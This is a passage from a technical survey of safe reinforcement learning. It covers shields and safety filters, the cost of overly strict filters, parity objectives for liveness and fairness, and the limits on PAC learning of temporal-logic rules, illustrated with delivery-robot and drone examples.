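In theory the penalty leaves the best achievable reward unchanged, because a policy that never proposes a blocked action never incurs it. In practice the penalty can help or hurt. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) compared ways of assigning credit on a simulated drone, using five learning algorithms with ten random seeds each. Crediting the proposed action and adding a penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions. Crediting the executed action instead helped when the filter chose the nearest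 safe action, but hurt when it chose one at random. So following the advice to credit the executed action matches each reward to the action that produced it, but doesn't always give the fastest learning.

Choosing the nearest safe action, known as projection, can also stall learning. Suppose the safe limit for a motor's thrust is 5 and the best thrust is 4. If the agent proposes 7, the filter reduces it to 5. It also reduces 6 and 8 to 5, so small changes to the proposal give the agent no sign that less thrust would be better. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this "action aliasing". They proved that the best achievable value is the same whether the designer treats the filter as part of the environment or as part of the policy, but aliasing can keep an agent from reaching that value either way. In their drone example, the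 proposed action was still outside the safe range after 50 updates.

### The filtered MDP

Engineers often call a shield for a continuous system, such as a car or a drone, a safety filter. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) proved that a perfect filter does not limit how well an agent can eventually perform, although many engineers have assumed that filters do.

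Let Ω* be the largest set of states within which an agent can stay forever without failing. For each state s in Ω*, let A_safe(s) be the set of actions that are certain to lead to a state in Ω*. A perfect filter φ leaves actions in A_safe(s) unchanged and replaces any other proposed action with one from A_safe(s). The filtered MDP is the original environment with φ built in, so proposing action a in state s has the effect and reward of taking φ(s, a).

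The theorem assumes that the agent starts in Ω*, that rewards are bounded, and that the environment and the filter do not change over time. It then guarantees three things:

- The agent never fails during training, whichever learning algorithm it uses.
- An algorithm that converges on ordinary discounted MDPs also converges on the filtered one, provided that its usual conditions, such as enough exploration, hold there too.
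- If a policy is within ε of the best value in the filtered MDP, then the same policy, run through the filter, is within ε of the best value that any safe policy can reach in the original environment.

To prove the third claim, Oh and colleagues compare the equations for the best value in the two problems. Writing s′ for the next state, the best value for safe policies satisfies

V(s) = max over a in A_safe(s) of { r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] }.

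In the filtered MDP the maximum runs over all actions, but φ(s, a) takes the place of a:

V(s) = max over all a of { r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ E[V(s′)] }.

As a ranges over all the actions, φ(s, a) takes every safe action as a value and no others, so the two maxima are equal. (With infinitely many actions, a least upper bound replaces the maximum.) For example, in M1 the robot can propose "up", "right", "down" or "stay". If the filter turns "down" into "stay", these four proposals have the same effects as the three safe actions. Because γ is below 1, the equation has only one bounded solution, so the best values of the two problems are the same. A policy in the filtered MDP also produces the same runs and rewards as its filtered version in the original environment, so if either falls short of the best value by at most ε, so does the other.

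Oh and colleagues present their theorem as the first proof that safety and performance separate completely. Wen and colleagues had already proved a version for finite deterministic games with worst-case reward, but the new theorem also covers random transitions and continuous states and actions. It does not cover how long learning takes. It also concerns only the performance lost by guaranteeing a rule, so even a perfect filter does not reduce the performance lost to the rule itself.

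They tested the idea on a simulated car in two tasks, one with 72 sensor readings and the other with 40. Exact methods for computing a perfect filter become impractical above about six continuous dimensions, so they trained a neural network to estimate which states were safe and to supply a fallback policy. One filter simulated each proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and allowed the action only if the car could come to a safe stop. With this filter, the car had no violations in either task over five training runs. A filter that used only the network's estimate allowed some violations, but fewer than either of the two methods without a filter.

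The filtered agents earned at least as much reward as the unfiltered ones. A filter cannot raise the highest reward possible in principle, so any advantage must have come from better learning within the limited training time. Neither filter was perfect in the theorem's sense, so the results are stronger evidence for safety during training than for optimality.

### Filters that are too strict

A shield can be completely safe and still block harmless actions, so *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines soundness and approximate optimality as separate properties.

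Suppose the designer of the nine-cell floor isn't sure whether M2 slopes towards the bottom row, and so uses an abstraction in which any action in M2 may end in B2. The search then removes M2 as well, so the robot has to go round through the top row. Each trip between M1 and the office takes four moves instead of two. If the robot earns 1 per delivery and returns to M1 for every parcel, its long-run average reward per move falls from 1/4 to 1/8, and its discounted reward with γ = 0.9 falls from 2.62 to 1.28. If the designer is also unsure whether T2 slopes towards M2, the search removes T2 too, and the robot can never reach the office.

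All three shields are correct, but one lets the robot earn the full safe reward, another half of it, and the third nothing. More training cannot recover the loss, because the agent is already learning the best policy its shield allows. In general, a correct shield can remove as much as the entire reward.

Real filters are often too strict because checking safety exactly is too hard. Krasowski and colleagues explain that a safety check usually overestimates the set of states an action could lead to, so it may reject a safe action but never accepts an unsafe one. Their method lets an agent choose from a continuous range of safe actions, but that range must be a box with the same centre as the full range of actions, which can exclude many safe ones.

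Könighofer and colleagues show how a shield's strictness affects reward, using a drone that delivers a package among buildings, where wind has a 5% chance of pushing it off course. They compared shields that limited the risk of a crash within 20 steps to 0, 0.03 or 0.05. With the zero-risk shield, the drone took the longest route and its final reward was lower than with the other two. That loss follows from the safety requirement if the designer needs zero risk, but if a risk of 0.03 would have been acceptable, the shield is too strict and the loss is avoidable.

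Blocking safe actions doesn't always reduce the best achievable reward. *Safety through Permissibility* (Politowicz, Mazumder and Liu, 2024) describes a shield that blocks unsafe actions and also safe ones that can never be part of an optimal policy. This speeds up learning, but the designer has to know which safe actions can be blocked.

### Experiments with shields

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in four settings, one of which used two different grids.

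| Task | Rule | Time to build the shield | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9-by-9 grid | No crashes, and no more than two steps in a row on a bomb | 2 seconds | Faster learning than without a shield |
| 15-by-9 grid | No crashes into walls or another moving robot | 0.6 seconds | Optimal path in one of four shielded versions |
| Car driving round a block | No crashes into walls | 2 seconds | Faster learning and no crashes |
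| Seaquest, a submarine video game | Surface before oxygen runs out, but not early without divers | Not reported | Same score as without a shield |
| Water tank | The tank and valve rules above | Under 1 second | Same optimal policy, reached sooner |

Without a shield, the car was still crashing at the end of training. The results on the 15-by-9 grid show that an agent can fail to find the best policy even when the shield allows it. The agent found the optimal path only when it ranked three actions for the shield instead of choosing one and received no penalty for blocked actions. In the other three versions, it settled on a worse path.

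In another demonstration by Könighofer and colleagues, a drone had to avoid a second drone, which the shield's model represented as trying to hit it. The shielded agent never broke the safety rule and learned in a fraction of the time the unshielded agent needed. The unshielded agent eventually earned a similar reward, but only after many violations.

### Drawbacks

Könighofer and colleagues name three drawbacks of shields. First, they sometimes slow learning. Visiting unsafe states can help an agent understand its task, and a restrictive shield may prevent the exploration the agent needs to find the best policy. Shields that correct an action after the agent has chosen it can cause particular trouble, for the reasons discussed above.

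Second, computing a shield can take too much time and memory. The backward search has to cover the whole game, which can have an enormous number of states in a realistic environment. Designers can reduce that number by leaving out features that don't affect safety, such as the drone's destination. Current methods can handle billions of states, but some real applications would need far more.

Finally, the guarantee depends on the model being accurate. If the model wrongly treats a dangerous state as harmless, the shield will let the agent enter it. For example, a shield that keeps a drone out of every state marked "collision" may still let it crash if the drone's vision system fails to recognise an obstacle.

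## 2018: liveness and fairness when the possible transitions are known

No single action breaks a rule like "visit the charger again and again", so blocking forbidden actions is not enough to enforce it. The agent has to keep fulfilling the rule while it learns, and Křetínský and colleagues worked out how much reward it loses by doing so.

The agent initially knows which transitions are possible and a positive lower bound, π_min, on their probabilities. It must learn the probabilities and the rewards, which lie between 0 and 1, during a single endless run. It must also satisfy a parity objective, in which the smallest number ("priority") seen infinitely often is even, while earning the highest possible long-run average reward.

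Before it moves, the agent deletes from the map every state from which it cannot keep the rule. It needs only the map to find these states, because they don't depend on the exact probabilities.

### Earlier work with a known model

Work on combining the two aims began in 2005 with mean-payoff parity games, where a player maximises average reward while ensuring a parity objective against an opponent. According to *Faster Algorithms for Mean-Payoff Parity Games* (2017), researchers have since used these games to define how permissive a strategy is. In *Energy and Mean-Payoff Parity Markov Decision Processes* (2011), Chatterjee and Doyen replaced the opponent with chance. They asked whether an agent can, with probability one, both satisfy the parity objective and keep its average reward above a threshold. The agent may need infinite memory to do both.

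*Minimizing Expected Cost Under Hard Boolean Constraints, with Applications to Quantitative Synthesis* (Almagor, Kupferman and Velner, 2016) requires the agent to satisfy the parity objective on every run while minimising its expected average cost. It proves that an optimal policy may not exist, and that policies with finite memory may not even come close to the best achievable cost. In all this work, the agent has the full model and does not need to learn anything.

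### End components

An end component is a set of states, together with some of the actions available in each, such that none of these actions can lead out of the set and the agent can use them to get from any state in the set to any other. An agent can therefore stay in an end component forever and visit every state in it infinitely often. In the delivery robot's building, the hall, the slow route, the office and the charger form an end component if we leave out the fast route. The bottom of the stairwell is an end component by itself.

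Under any policy, the agent's run will, with probability one, eventually settle in some end component and visit every state there infinitely often. The parity objective and the long-run average are unaffected by any finite initial part of the run, so they depend only on what happens after it settles. The best achievable average is also the same from every state of an end component.

An end component is good if its smallest priority is even. The one described above is good for the charger rule because it contains the charger, which has priority 0. The hall, the slow route and the office without the charger also form an end component, but not a good one. An end component that is not good can contain a smaller one that is. If the whole environment is a single end component and the agent can keep the rule from every state, the environment contains at least one good end component. The best average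 that a compliant policy can approach is then the highest average available in any good component.

### Learning the best average without a rule

Suppose first that there is no rule and the whole environment is one end component. The agent takes random actions for a fixed number of steps to estimate the transition probabilities, then computes the best memoryless policy for the estimated model and follows it forever. For any ε and γ, a long enough exploration phase brings the average reward within ε of the best possible with probability at least 1 − γ.

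An agent with unlimited memory can do better by alternating between exploration and exploitation forever. It adds to all its earlier statistics in each exploration phase, then exploits for long enough to outweigh the reward lost to exploring. The average reward then reaches the best value exactly, with probability one.

The agent uses π_min to decide how long to explore. In *Finite-Memory Near-Optimal Learning for Markov Decision Processes with Long-Run Average Reward*, Křetínský, Michel and colleagues (2020) simulated an environment where one action paid 0.1 per step and another had a 1-in-1,000 chance of leading to a state that paid 1 per step. They set the exploration phases to 1,000 steps without accounting for that probability. Most of the 150 simulated runs never found the better state, and the average reward was 0.262. Longer exploration could have brought the average as close to 1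 as desired.

The bounds in the 2018 proofs are far too large to use in practice. In an environment with ten states, two actions and π_min = 0.1, the formulas require more than 10²² exploration episodes of ten steps each for the agent to come within 0.1 of the best average with probability 95%. They allow for the worst case, in which the agent reaches a particular state only if ten random choices and ten chance events all go right. Agarwal, Guha and colleagues (2022), in *PAC Statistical Model Checking of Mean Payoff in Discrete- and Continuous-Time MDP*, later gave a PAC algorithm for computing the best average in an unknown MDP, also without a rule.

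### Keeping the rule with probability one

Křetínský and colleagues illustrate the almost-sure case with a small environment. From a central state, the agent can take action a or action b. Each leads at random to one of two states and then back to the centre. One of the states reached by a has priority 0 and every other state has priority 1, so the agent has to keep taking a. Action a gives an average reward of 1 − x and b gives 1 − y, where x and y are unknown probabilities.

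The agent proceeds as follows:

1. Try both actions often enough to estimate x and y within ε, with probability at least 1 − γ.
2. If a seems at least as good as b, take a forever.
3. If b seems better, take b K times, then a once, and repeat this forever.

Each time the agent takes a, it has the same positive chance of reaching the required state. Over infinitely many attempts it gets there infinitely often with probability one.

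If b really is better, the average reward is (1 − y) − (x − y)/(K + 1). Suppose x = 0.8 and y = 0.2, so that b gives a reward of 0.8 and a gives 0.2. The average is then 0.74 with K = 9, 0.794 with K = 99 and 0.7994 with K = 999. Rewards never exceed 1, so with K = 99 the rule reduces the average by at most 0.01, whatever x and y are. A wrong estimate can reduce the reward further, but the agent still satisfies the rule, because it keeps taking a whether or not the estimate is right.

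The same method works in any good end component. Instead of taking action *a* once, the agent takes as many random steps as there are states, which gives it a positive chance of reaching a state with the smallest priority. If the end component isn't good but contains good ones, the agent first explores all of it and picks the good one with the highest estimated average. It moves at random until it gets there, then alternates as before.

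With unlimited memory, a good end component needs no special method. The learning strategy that alternates forever between exploring and exploiting already visits every state infinitely often, and so satisfies the rule, with probability one. It also earns exactly the best long-run average reward.

### Keeping the rule on every run

Sure satisfaction is harder because the agent must comply even on runs where every random outcome is unfavourable. For example, if another robot randomly occupies the charger half the time, no policy can guarantee charging there again and again. If the basement has a second charger that is always free, the robot can guarantee that it keeps the rule by going there and staying. But there is no way back up from the basement, so it will never deliver another parcel.

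The robot can nearly always avoid this. It makes deliveries for a while and then tries the upstairs charger up to ten times. If it gets in, it delivers for longer and then tries up to eleven times in the next round, twelve in the one after, and so on. If every try in a round fails, it goes to the basement for good. Every possible run complies, because the robot either charges upstairs infinitely often or ends up at the basement charger. The probability that it ever goes to the basement for good is less than 2⁻¹⁰ + 2⁻¹¹ + 2⁻¹² + …, which is 2⁻⁹, or about 0.2%. If it never does, its long-run average is 1/3, the best possible.

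The limit on tries must keep growing. With a fixed limit of ten, each round fails with probability 1/1,024, so with probability one the robot eventually goes to the basement and its average is 0. Every finite-memory policy that surely keeps the rule has the same problem, because finite memory can't keep track of a limit that grows forever. In a similar example by Almagor and colleagues, every compliant finite-memory policy has an average cost of 10, while policies with infinite memory can get the expected cost as close to 1 as desired.

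This gap matters less in practice than in theory. With a fixed limit of 60 tries, the robot would last about 10¹⁸ rounds on average before giving up. Those rounds don't affect the long-run average because there are finitely many of them.

Almagor and colleagues also identified when finite memory is enough. The end component must have a finite-memory policy that reaches the required state with probability one and still obeys the rule on the exceptional runs that never get there. A building whose only charger is always free meets this condition.

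Křetínský and colleagues extended the strategy of trying and eventually giving up to an agent that is still learning:

1. Alternate between exploring and exploiting in ever longer episodes.
2. At scheduled checks, see whether the smallest even priority has appeared since the last check.
3. If it has not, switch forever to a policy that surely keeps the rule.

The agent doesn't know how likely it is to reach the required state, but it can calculate a lower bound from π_min, the number of states and the number of actions. It spaces out the checks so that the chance of failing is at most 2⁻ᵏ at the first, 2⁻ᵏ⁻¹ at the second, and so on. A large enough k keeps the sum of these chances below any chosen γ. In a good end component, the agent then complies on every run and earns exactly the best average with probability at least 1 − γ.

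### Why certainty can cost reward

The probability γ of poor reward can be as small as the designer likes, but in some environments it can't be zero. An example with three states, with priorities 2, 1 and 0, proves this. A safe action keeps the agent at priority 2 and earns nothing. A risky action takes it through priority 1 and, with some unknown probability, on to priority 0, where it earns a reward of 1.

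If the agent keeps gambling and every gamble fails, the smallest priority it sees infinitely often is 1, which breaks the rule. A policy that surely keeps the rule must therefore stop gambling for good after some finite series of failures. Any such series has positive probability, and after it the agent earns nothing more. A policy that only has to comply almost surely can ignore the run in which every gamble fails, because that run has probability zero.

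In these environments, requiring certainty doesn't lower the best average the agent can aim for. It only adds a small chance that the agent will get a much lower average. The agent gives up more when there are states from which it can't be certain to comply, because it has to avoid them all.

### What finite memory can learn

Finite memory can also limit reward when there is no rule, but an agent with finite memory can still come within ε of the best average with probability one. Křetínský and colleagues showed this in 2020, correcting the 2018 paper's claim that it was impossible because there is always some chance that the agent's estimates are badly wrong. Their agent explores for a fixed time, exploits what it has learned for a fixed time, then forgets everything and starts again. Each bad estimate affects only one episode, and long enough phases make bad estimates rare, so with probability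 one their effect on the average stays below ε.

The 2018 paper was right that finite memory can't guarantee the exact best average. Suppose action a pays 0.5 on average and b pays an unknown p. If an agent with n memory states ever takes a with certainty n + 1 times in a row, it must have revisited a memory state, so it will repeat a forever, which is a mistake if p = 0.75. If it never does this, it keeps taking b on some fixed share of its turns, which is a mistake if p = 0.25. In 50 simulated runs with p = 0.75, the forgetful agent averaged 0.739 after 33,000 steps.

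This correction also improves the 2018 result for almost-sure rules. In a good end component, the forgetful agent's repeated exploration reaches the required state infinitely often with probability one. The agent therefore keeps the rule and comes within ε of the best average, both with probability one.

### "Keep doing Y" and "eventually stop doing X"

"Keep doing Y" is a recurrence rule, like the charger rule, so any end component that contains Y is good. The agent can stay where the reward is highest and do Y arbitrarily rarely.

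"Eventually stop doing X" is a persistence rule, which gives X priority 1 and everything else priority 2. An end component that contains X is not good, so the agent has to move to a smaller one without X. If the best reward depends on X, the agent loses that reward permanently. The robot can keep visiting the charger and still earn an average as close to 1/3 as desired, but if it must eventually park there permanently, its average is 0. Delaying the parking would help under discounted reward, but it doesn't help here because a finite delay has no effect on the long-run average.

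A recurrence rule can also greatly reduce long-run reward if Y lies outside the end component with the best reward. If the only charger were in the basement, the robot would lose all of its long-run reward by following the rule "visit the charger again and again". A persistence rule doesn't reduce long-run reward if the best policy has no need for X.

Persistence rules can also force the agent to stop learning. In another example from the 2018 paper, five states are arranged in a row. The middle state has priority 1 and the others have priority 2, so the two states on each side form a good end component. The agent must eventually stop crossing the middle and stay on one side. Křetínský and colleagues said in a 2018 talk that global exploration "must be made finite".

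Suppose the two sides are wings of a building, and a delivery attempt succeeds with probability 0.6 in the west wing and 0.5 in the east. If the robot makes 100 attempts in each wing and chooses the one with more successes, it picks the wrong wing about 8% of the time. With 1,000 attempts in each, the chance of error falls to about 3 in a million, but no finite number of attempts makes it zero. Therefore, no policy can guarantee near-optimal reward with probability one. A policy also cannot guarantee the exact optimum with high probability, because the difference between the wings may be too small to detect before the robot has to choose. If the rule were instead to keep crossing the middle, the robot could compare the wings forever and correct its mistakes.

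The table shows the best guarantees for an agent that knows only the map and π_min. The last column covers end components that are not good but contain a good one. In that column, "best" means the best that a compliant policy can approach.

| Rule satisfied | Memory | Reward in a good end component | Reward in one that only contains a good one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost surely | Finite | Within ε of the best, with probability one | Within ε of the best, with probability at least 1 − γ |
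| Almost surely | Infinite | Exactly the best, with probability one | Within ε of the best, with probability at least 1 − γ |
| Surely | Finite | May be far below the best, even with a known model | May be far below the best, even with a known model |
| Surely | Infinite | Exactly the best, with probability at least 1 − γ | Within ε of the best, with probability at least 1 − γ |

### Fairness as a parity objective

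Parity objectives also cover fairness, such as the rule "if requests keep coming, keep answering them", or GF request → GF answer. Answers get priority 0, requests priority 1 and everything else priority 2. If the agent answers infinitely often, the smallest recurring priority is 0, so the run satisfies the rule. If requests keep coming but the answers stop, the smallest recurring priority is 1, and the run violates the rule. If both stop, it is 2, and the run satisfies the rule.

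Weak fairness needs only two priorities. The rule "if the charger stays free from some point on, use it again and again" means that the charger is infinitely often either occupied or in use by the robot. Those moments get priority 0 and all others get priority 1, so this is a recurrence rule.

A rule that covers several customers needs some memory. To serve each of n customers repeatedly, the agent can record which customer is next and move on to the next one after serving that customer. Completing a round gets priority 0 and everything else gets priority 1. This takes n copies of the map, one for each customer who could be next.

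This kind of fairness can reduce reward very little and still be of little use to customers. Suppose a server earns 1 for each premium job and nothing for each basic job, and both kinds are always waiting. If it does 99 premium jobs for every basic one, it satisfies the rule and earns an average of 0.99 per job. As with the charger, it can satisfy the rule and average exactly 1 only by making the gaps between basic jobs longer and longer, so there is no limit on how long a basic customer may wait.

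The agent may also be able to influence whether requests arrive. If it can move to a part of the environment where nobody makes requests, it can satisfy the rule without ever answering again.

### What a conversion to safety can lose

Bernet and colleagues turned liveness games into safety games by limiting the time between visits to a required state. Křetínský and colleagues point out that an agent learning inside such a safety game can end up with a reward arbitrarily far from the best.

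Suppose the charger is always free, but a corridor of ten cells separates it from the hall. Besides the charger, there are 13 positions: the corridor cells, the hall, the office and the halfway point of the slow route. The construction by Bernet and colleagues therefore allows at most 13 steps between visits to the charger. A trip from the charger to the office and back takes 25 steps, so the robot never delivers another parcel after its first charge. Its average is 0, although the original rule allows averages arbitrarily close to 1/3.

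A higher limit solves the problem in this building. With a limit of 25 steps, the robot makes one delivery per trip and averages 0.04, while a limit of 10,000 raises the average to 0.3326. But no fixed limit works for the robot with the randomly occupied charger upstairs and the free one in the basement, because it eventually has to go to the basement for good, and its average falls to 0. The safety game treats chance as an opponent who might keep the charger occupied forever, even though this almost never happens.

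### More than one end component

Many environments have several end components, and the agent may be unable to return to one after leaving it. Křetínský and colleagues guarantee near-optimal reward only relative to the end component in which the run settles. The agent follows a rule-keeping policy until it enters a new end component that contains a good one, and then starts learning there. If the agent has to give up, the fallback policy may take it elsewhere, where it must start learning afresh because small chances of failure from several components could otherwise add up in one of them. The theorem doesn't specify which end component the agent should choose, because the agent can't compare their rewards without visiting them.

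Not knowing all the transitions makes this problem worse. In the 2020 paper, Křetínský and colleagues studied agents that know some transitions exist but are unsure about others, and that have no behavioural requirement to satisfy. One agent explores every region that might be an end component, and so risks falling out of it. A more cautious agent takes only actions that are certain to keep it in the end component where it started. In one simulated example, where the best average reward was 0.9, the first agent eventually falls into a trap with a reward of 0.1, while the cautious agent's average approaches 0.3.

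## From 2021: what can be learned when the environment is unknown

The learning agents in the 2018 work start with a map of the possible transitions. Without a map, an agent knows only which states and actions exist, and it has to discover what each action does by trying it. Yang and colleagues proved that in this setting an LTL rule can have a PAC guarantee, which requires only a polynomial number of samples, if and only if the rule is finitary. "Reach the office within ten steps" can therefore have such a guarantee, but "eventually reach the office" and "never enter the stairwell" cannot.

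In this work the value of a policy is the probability that it satisfies the rule, and there is no separate reward. A robot that does nothing useful can therefore be optimal for a safety rule. If the best policy always complies, a policy within ε = 0.02 of it may break the rule on one run in fifty. So an algorithm that maximises the probability of compliance does not solve the problem of earning as much reward as possible while complying. The impossibility results also apply to that problem, because solving it also requires learning to comply.

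### Two buildings with jammed doors

The proof uses two environments that a learner cannot tell apart. Suppose the robot stands in a hall with two doors and must try one at every step. The door it tries usually jams, but with probability p it opens, and the robot goes through and cannot come back. In one building, door 1 leads to the office (h) and door 2 to the stairwell (q). In the other building, the destinations are swapped. The robot can satisfy "eventually reach h" with probability one in either building by always trying the door to the office, but it doesn't know which building it is in.

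As long as the doors have jammed on every attempt, the robot's records are equally likely in both buildings, so it can only guess. The probability that the doors open at least once in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. If p is one in a million and N is 100,000, this is about 9.5%. The robot doesn't know p either, so it can't work out from a long series of jams how much longer to keep trying.

The doors are swapped between the two buildings, so a policy that reaches the office with probability x in one reaches it with probability 1 − x in the other. For ε below 1/2, no policy can be within ε of the best in both. After an uninformative record, the learner therefore fails at least half the time in at least one building. Its overall chance of failure there is at least ½(1 − p)ᴺ. To keep that below δ, it needs at least log(2δ)/log(1 − p) samples.

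| Chance that a door opens (p) | Chance of seeing one open in 100,000 attempts | Fewest samples for 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Almost 100% | 1,609 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 63% | About 161,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 9.5% | About 1.6 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 0.01% | About 1.6 billion |

The last column grows without limit as p shrinks, so no bound that leaves out p can be correct. The result holds even for a learner that can sample any action in any state without first having to reach that state.

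A deadline removes the difficulty. If the rule is "reach the office within ten steps" and p is one in a million, even the best policy succeeds only about once in 100,000 runs. Every policy is then near-optimal, so the robot doesn't need to know which building it is in. When p is large enough for the choice of door to matter within ten steps, it is also large enough for the robot to see a door open in a reasonable number of attempts. To prove that every finitary rule is learnable, Yang and colleagues turn the rule into an automaton, give a reward of 1 when the automaton accepts, and apply an existing PAC algorithm for tasks of fixed length. The automaton can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula, so learning with this guarantee may still take a great deal of data or computation.

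### Safety rules lose their advantage

"Never reach q" fails in these buildings just as "eventually reach h" does. With probability one, one of the doors eventually opens, so the robot avoids the stairwell only if it reaches the office. Any given policy is therefore as likely to satisfy one rule as the other.

Permissive strategies and shields made safety rules the easy case to guarantee, but they relied on knowing which transitions were possible. If the robot had that knowledge, it would know which door leads to the stairwell before touching either, and the value of p wouldn't matter. Otherwise, it has to learn from samples that something never happens. Adding an option to wait in the hall wouldn't solve the problem in general, because the robot would first have to know that waiting is harmless.

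Yang and colleagues extend the argument to every rule that isn't finitary. If a rule is not a guarantee rule, some compliant run repeats a loop forever, although after any number of rounds it could still take a turn that breaks the rule. If a rule is not a safety rule, the same is true of some violating run, except that the turn would satisfy the rule. A rule in both classes is finitary, so every other rule has at least one such loop. The proof places the loop in the hall, where one door continues the loop and the other leads to the turn that changes the outcome.

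Their experiments tested all 15 combinations of five existing ways of turning an LTL rule into rewards and three existing learning algorithms. In the two-door environment, they varied p from 0.1 down to 0.001 and the number of samples from 10 to 100,000, and estimated how often each method learned a policy within 0.1 of the best. For each p, the success rate rose from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve as the number of samples increased, and smaller values of p required more samples. The paper calls this growth in the number of samples needed exponential, but p fell by a constant factor at each step, so growth in proportion to 1/p, as in the lower bound, would look the same. A second task, a grid with traps and cells where the robot often failed to move, led to the same conclusion. The experiments illustrate the theorem, which is proved for all learning algorithms.

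### Why discounted reward cannot replace a rule

At about the same time, Alur, Bansal and colleagues proved in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that no PAC algorithm exists for the class of safety rules, and noted that a similar proof covers reachability. A single unlearnable safety rule is enough to prove their theorem, whereas Yang and colleagues consider every formula separately and so find the exact boundary between learnable and unlearnable formulas.

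Alur and colleagues trace the problem to a lack of robustness. Suppose a robot has to stay on a ledge forever. If its chance of slipping at each step is exactly zero, it complies with probability one, but if the chance is one in a billion, it will eventually slip with probability one. A tiny error in the model can therefore change a policy's probability of complying from one to zero. Under discounted reward, an error that small hardly changes a policy's value, which is why PAC algorithms for discounted reward exist.

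Alur and colleagues proved that no translation of rules into discounted rewards works in every environment, even for reachability or safety. The designer has to write the reward before knowing the probabilities, and so can't rely on such a translation to use one of those algorithms.

For example, suppose a robot can reach the office by a fast route, which succeeds with probability 0.99 and otherwise ends in the stairwell, or by waiting for a lift, which comes with probability 1/1,000 at each step and takes it to the office. Waiting satisfies "eventually reach the office" with probability one, so it is the better policy. But if the robot earns a single reward of 1 on arrival and γ is 0.9, the fast route is worth 0.99 and waiting is worth about 0.01. Raising γ to 0.99999 makes waiting worth 0.9901, slightly more than the fast route. If the lift then comes only once in 10,000 steps on average,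 waiting is worth 0.909 and the fast route is again worth more.

A more complex reward doesn't help, even one that depends on the whole history. The proof starts with an environment where the fast route has no risk and the lift never comes. Any correct reward must favour the fast route there by some margin. In a second environment, the fast route has a tiny risk of failure and the lift does come, but so rarely that discounting makes everything after its arrival negligible. The same reward still favours the fast route, although only waiting now satisfies the rule with probability one.

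Researchers have tried to get round this with adjustable parameters. In one method that Alur and colleagues describe, each visit to the charger ends the run with probability 1 − λ, and the learner maximises the chance that the run ends this way. If λ is close enough to 1, the learned policy is optimal for "visit the charger again and again", but how close it must be depends on probabilities that the learner doesn't know. Suppose a nearby charger has a 1-in-1,000 chance of breaking down for good after each visit, and the robot can reach a reliable one with probability 0.99. With λ = 0.9, the nearby charger scores 0.991 and the reliable one 0.99, so the learner chooses the nearby one, which satisfies the rule with probability zero. With λ = 0.99, the nearby charger scores only 0.910, so the learner chooses the reliable one. But if the risk of a breakdown is 1 in 100,000, the nearby charger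 scores 0.999 even with λ = 0.99, and the learner chooses it again.

### Changing the rule

Another approach is to start from an objective that is easier to learn. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023), in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, gave a general test for learnability, which is whether the objective is uniformly continuous. An objective assigns each run a score, and it is uniformly continuous if, for every ε > 0, there is a number H such that any two runs with the same first H steps have scores within ε of each other. Discounted reward meets this condition. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the total discounted rewards of two runs that agree for 44 steps differ by less than 0.1. The proof cuts the task off at step H and applies an algorithm for tasks of fixed length. If a program can also compute the score to any desired accuracy, the amount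 of computation is bounded too. These bounds need not be polynomial.

An LTL rule scores each run 1 or 0, so it passes the test only if the first H steps always determine the score, which is the definition of a finitary rule. The test is sufficient but not necessary for objectives in general, though for LTL rules it gives the same boundary as the 2021 theorem.

The 2023 paper applies the test to three objectives, including geometric LTL, a discounted version of temporal logic that Littman and colleagues proposed in 2017. In geometric LTL, each temporal operator expires after a random time. If the chance of expiry is 0.1 per step, "eventually reach the office" means reaching it within about ten steps on average. The robot prefers the fast route to the lift by 0.99 to 0.01, just as it did under discounted reward. "Never enter the stairwell" also expires. A policy with a one-in-a-million risk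 at every step breaks the expiring rule about once in 100,000 runs, but it breaks the original rule with probability one. The learner's guarantee is valid for the expiring rule, but the designer could easily mistake it for a guarantee about the original one.

The test also covers a method by Bozkurt and colleagues, whose objective approaches LTL as its discount factors approach 1. The objective is PAC-learnable for any fixed discount factors, but as with λ, the values that give the right policy depend on the unknown probabilities. A finitary rule with a deadline at least makes the change of meaning explicit, because the designer chooses the deadline.

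### Knowing something about the probabilities

A designer who wants to keep the original rule can instead assume a lower bound, p_min, on the probability of every possible transition, as in the 2018 work. The robot can then learn the map from samples. If p_min is 0.01 and an action has not led to the stairwell in 688 attempts, the robot can conclude that it never will, with less than a 0.1% chance of error. But the assumption has to be true. If the real risk is one in a million, 688 attempts will almost certainly not reveal it, and the robot will mark a dangerous action as safe.

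*A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) uses a different quantity, the ε-recurrence time T. For a given policy, T is the smallest number of steps in which a run has probability at least 1 − ε of settling in an end component and visiting every state there twice. For a whole MDP, T is the largest of these times over all memoryless policies. After T steps, what the agent has seen is probably a good guide to what will happen forever. In the two-door buildings with p at one in a million and ε = 0.05, T is about 3 million, so knowing T means knowing roughly how rare the important events are.

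Their algorithm, ω-PAC, needs T but no map. It works on the environment combined with the rule's automaton, as follows:

1. Treat every state and action with fewer than k samples as if it led to certain compliance.
2. Compute the best memoryless policy for this optimistic model.
3. Follow that policy from the starting state for T steps and record what happens.
4. Repeat until the agent has k samples of every action in every state that the policy can reach within T steps.

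The optimism in the first step leads the agent towards whatever it has not yet explored. With a suitable k, the final policy is within 6ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ. The agent follows a policy more than 9ε from the best for a bounded number of steps, and this bound grows roughly as |S|³|A|T³/ε⁴, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions.

In one experiment, a robot on a small grid with a trap had to visit two cells repeatedly. The combined model had 12 states, 4 actions and a recurrence time of 19. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the formula for k gives about 71 million samples per state and action to guarantee a policy within 0.3 of the best. The program took about 40 minutes, and every policy that Perez and colleagues observed was optimal. On a second task, much smaller values of k usually worked, so the formula probably requires far more samples than necessary.

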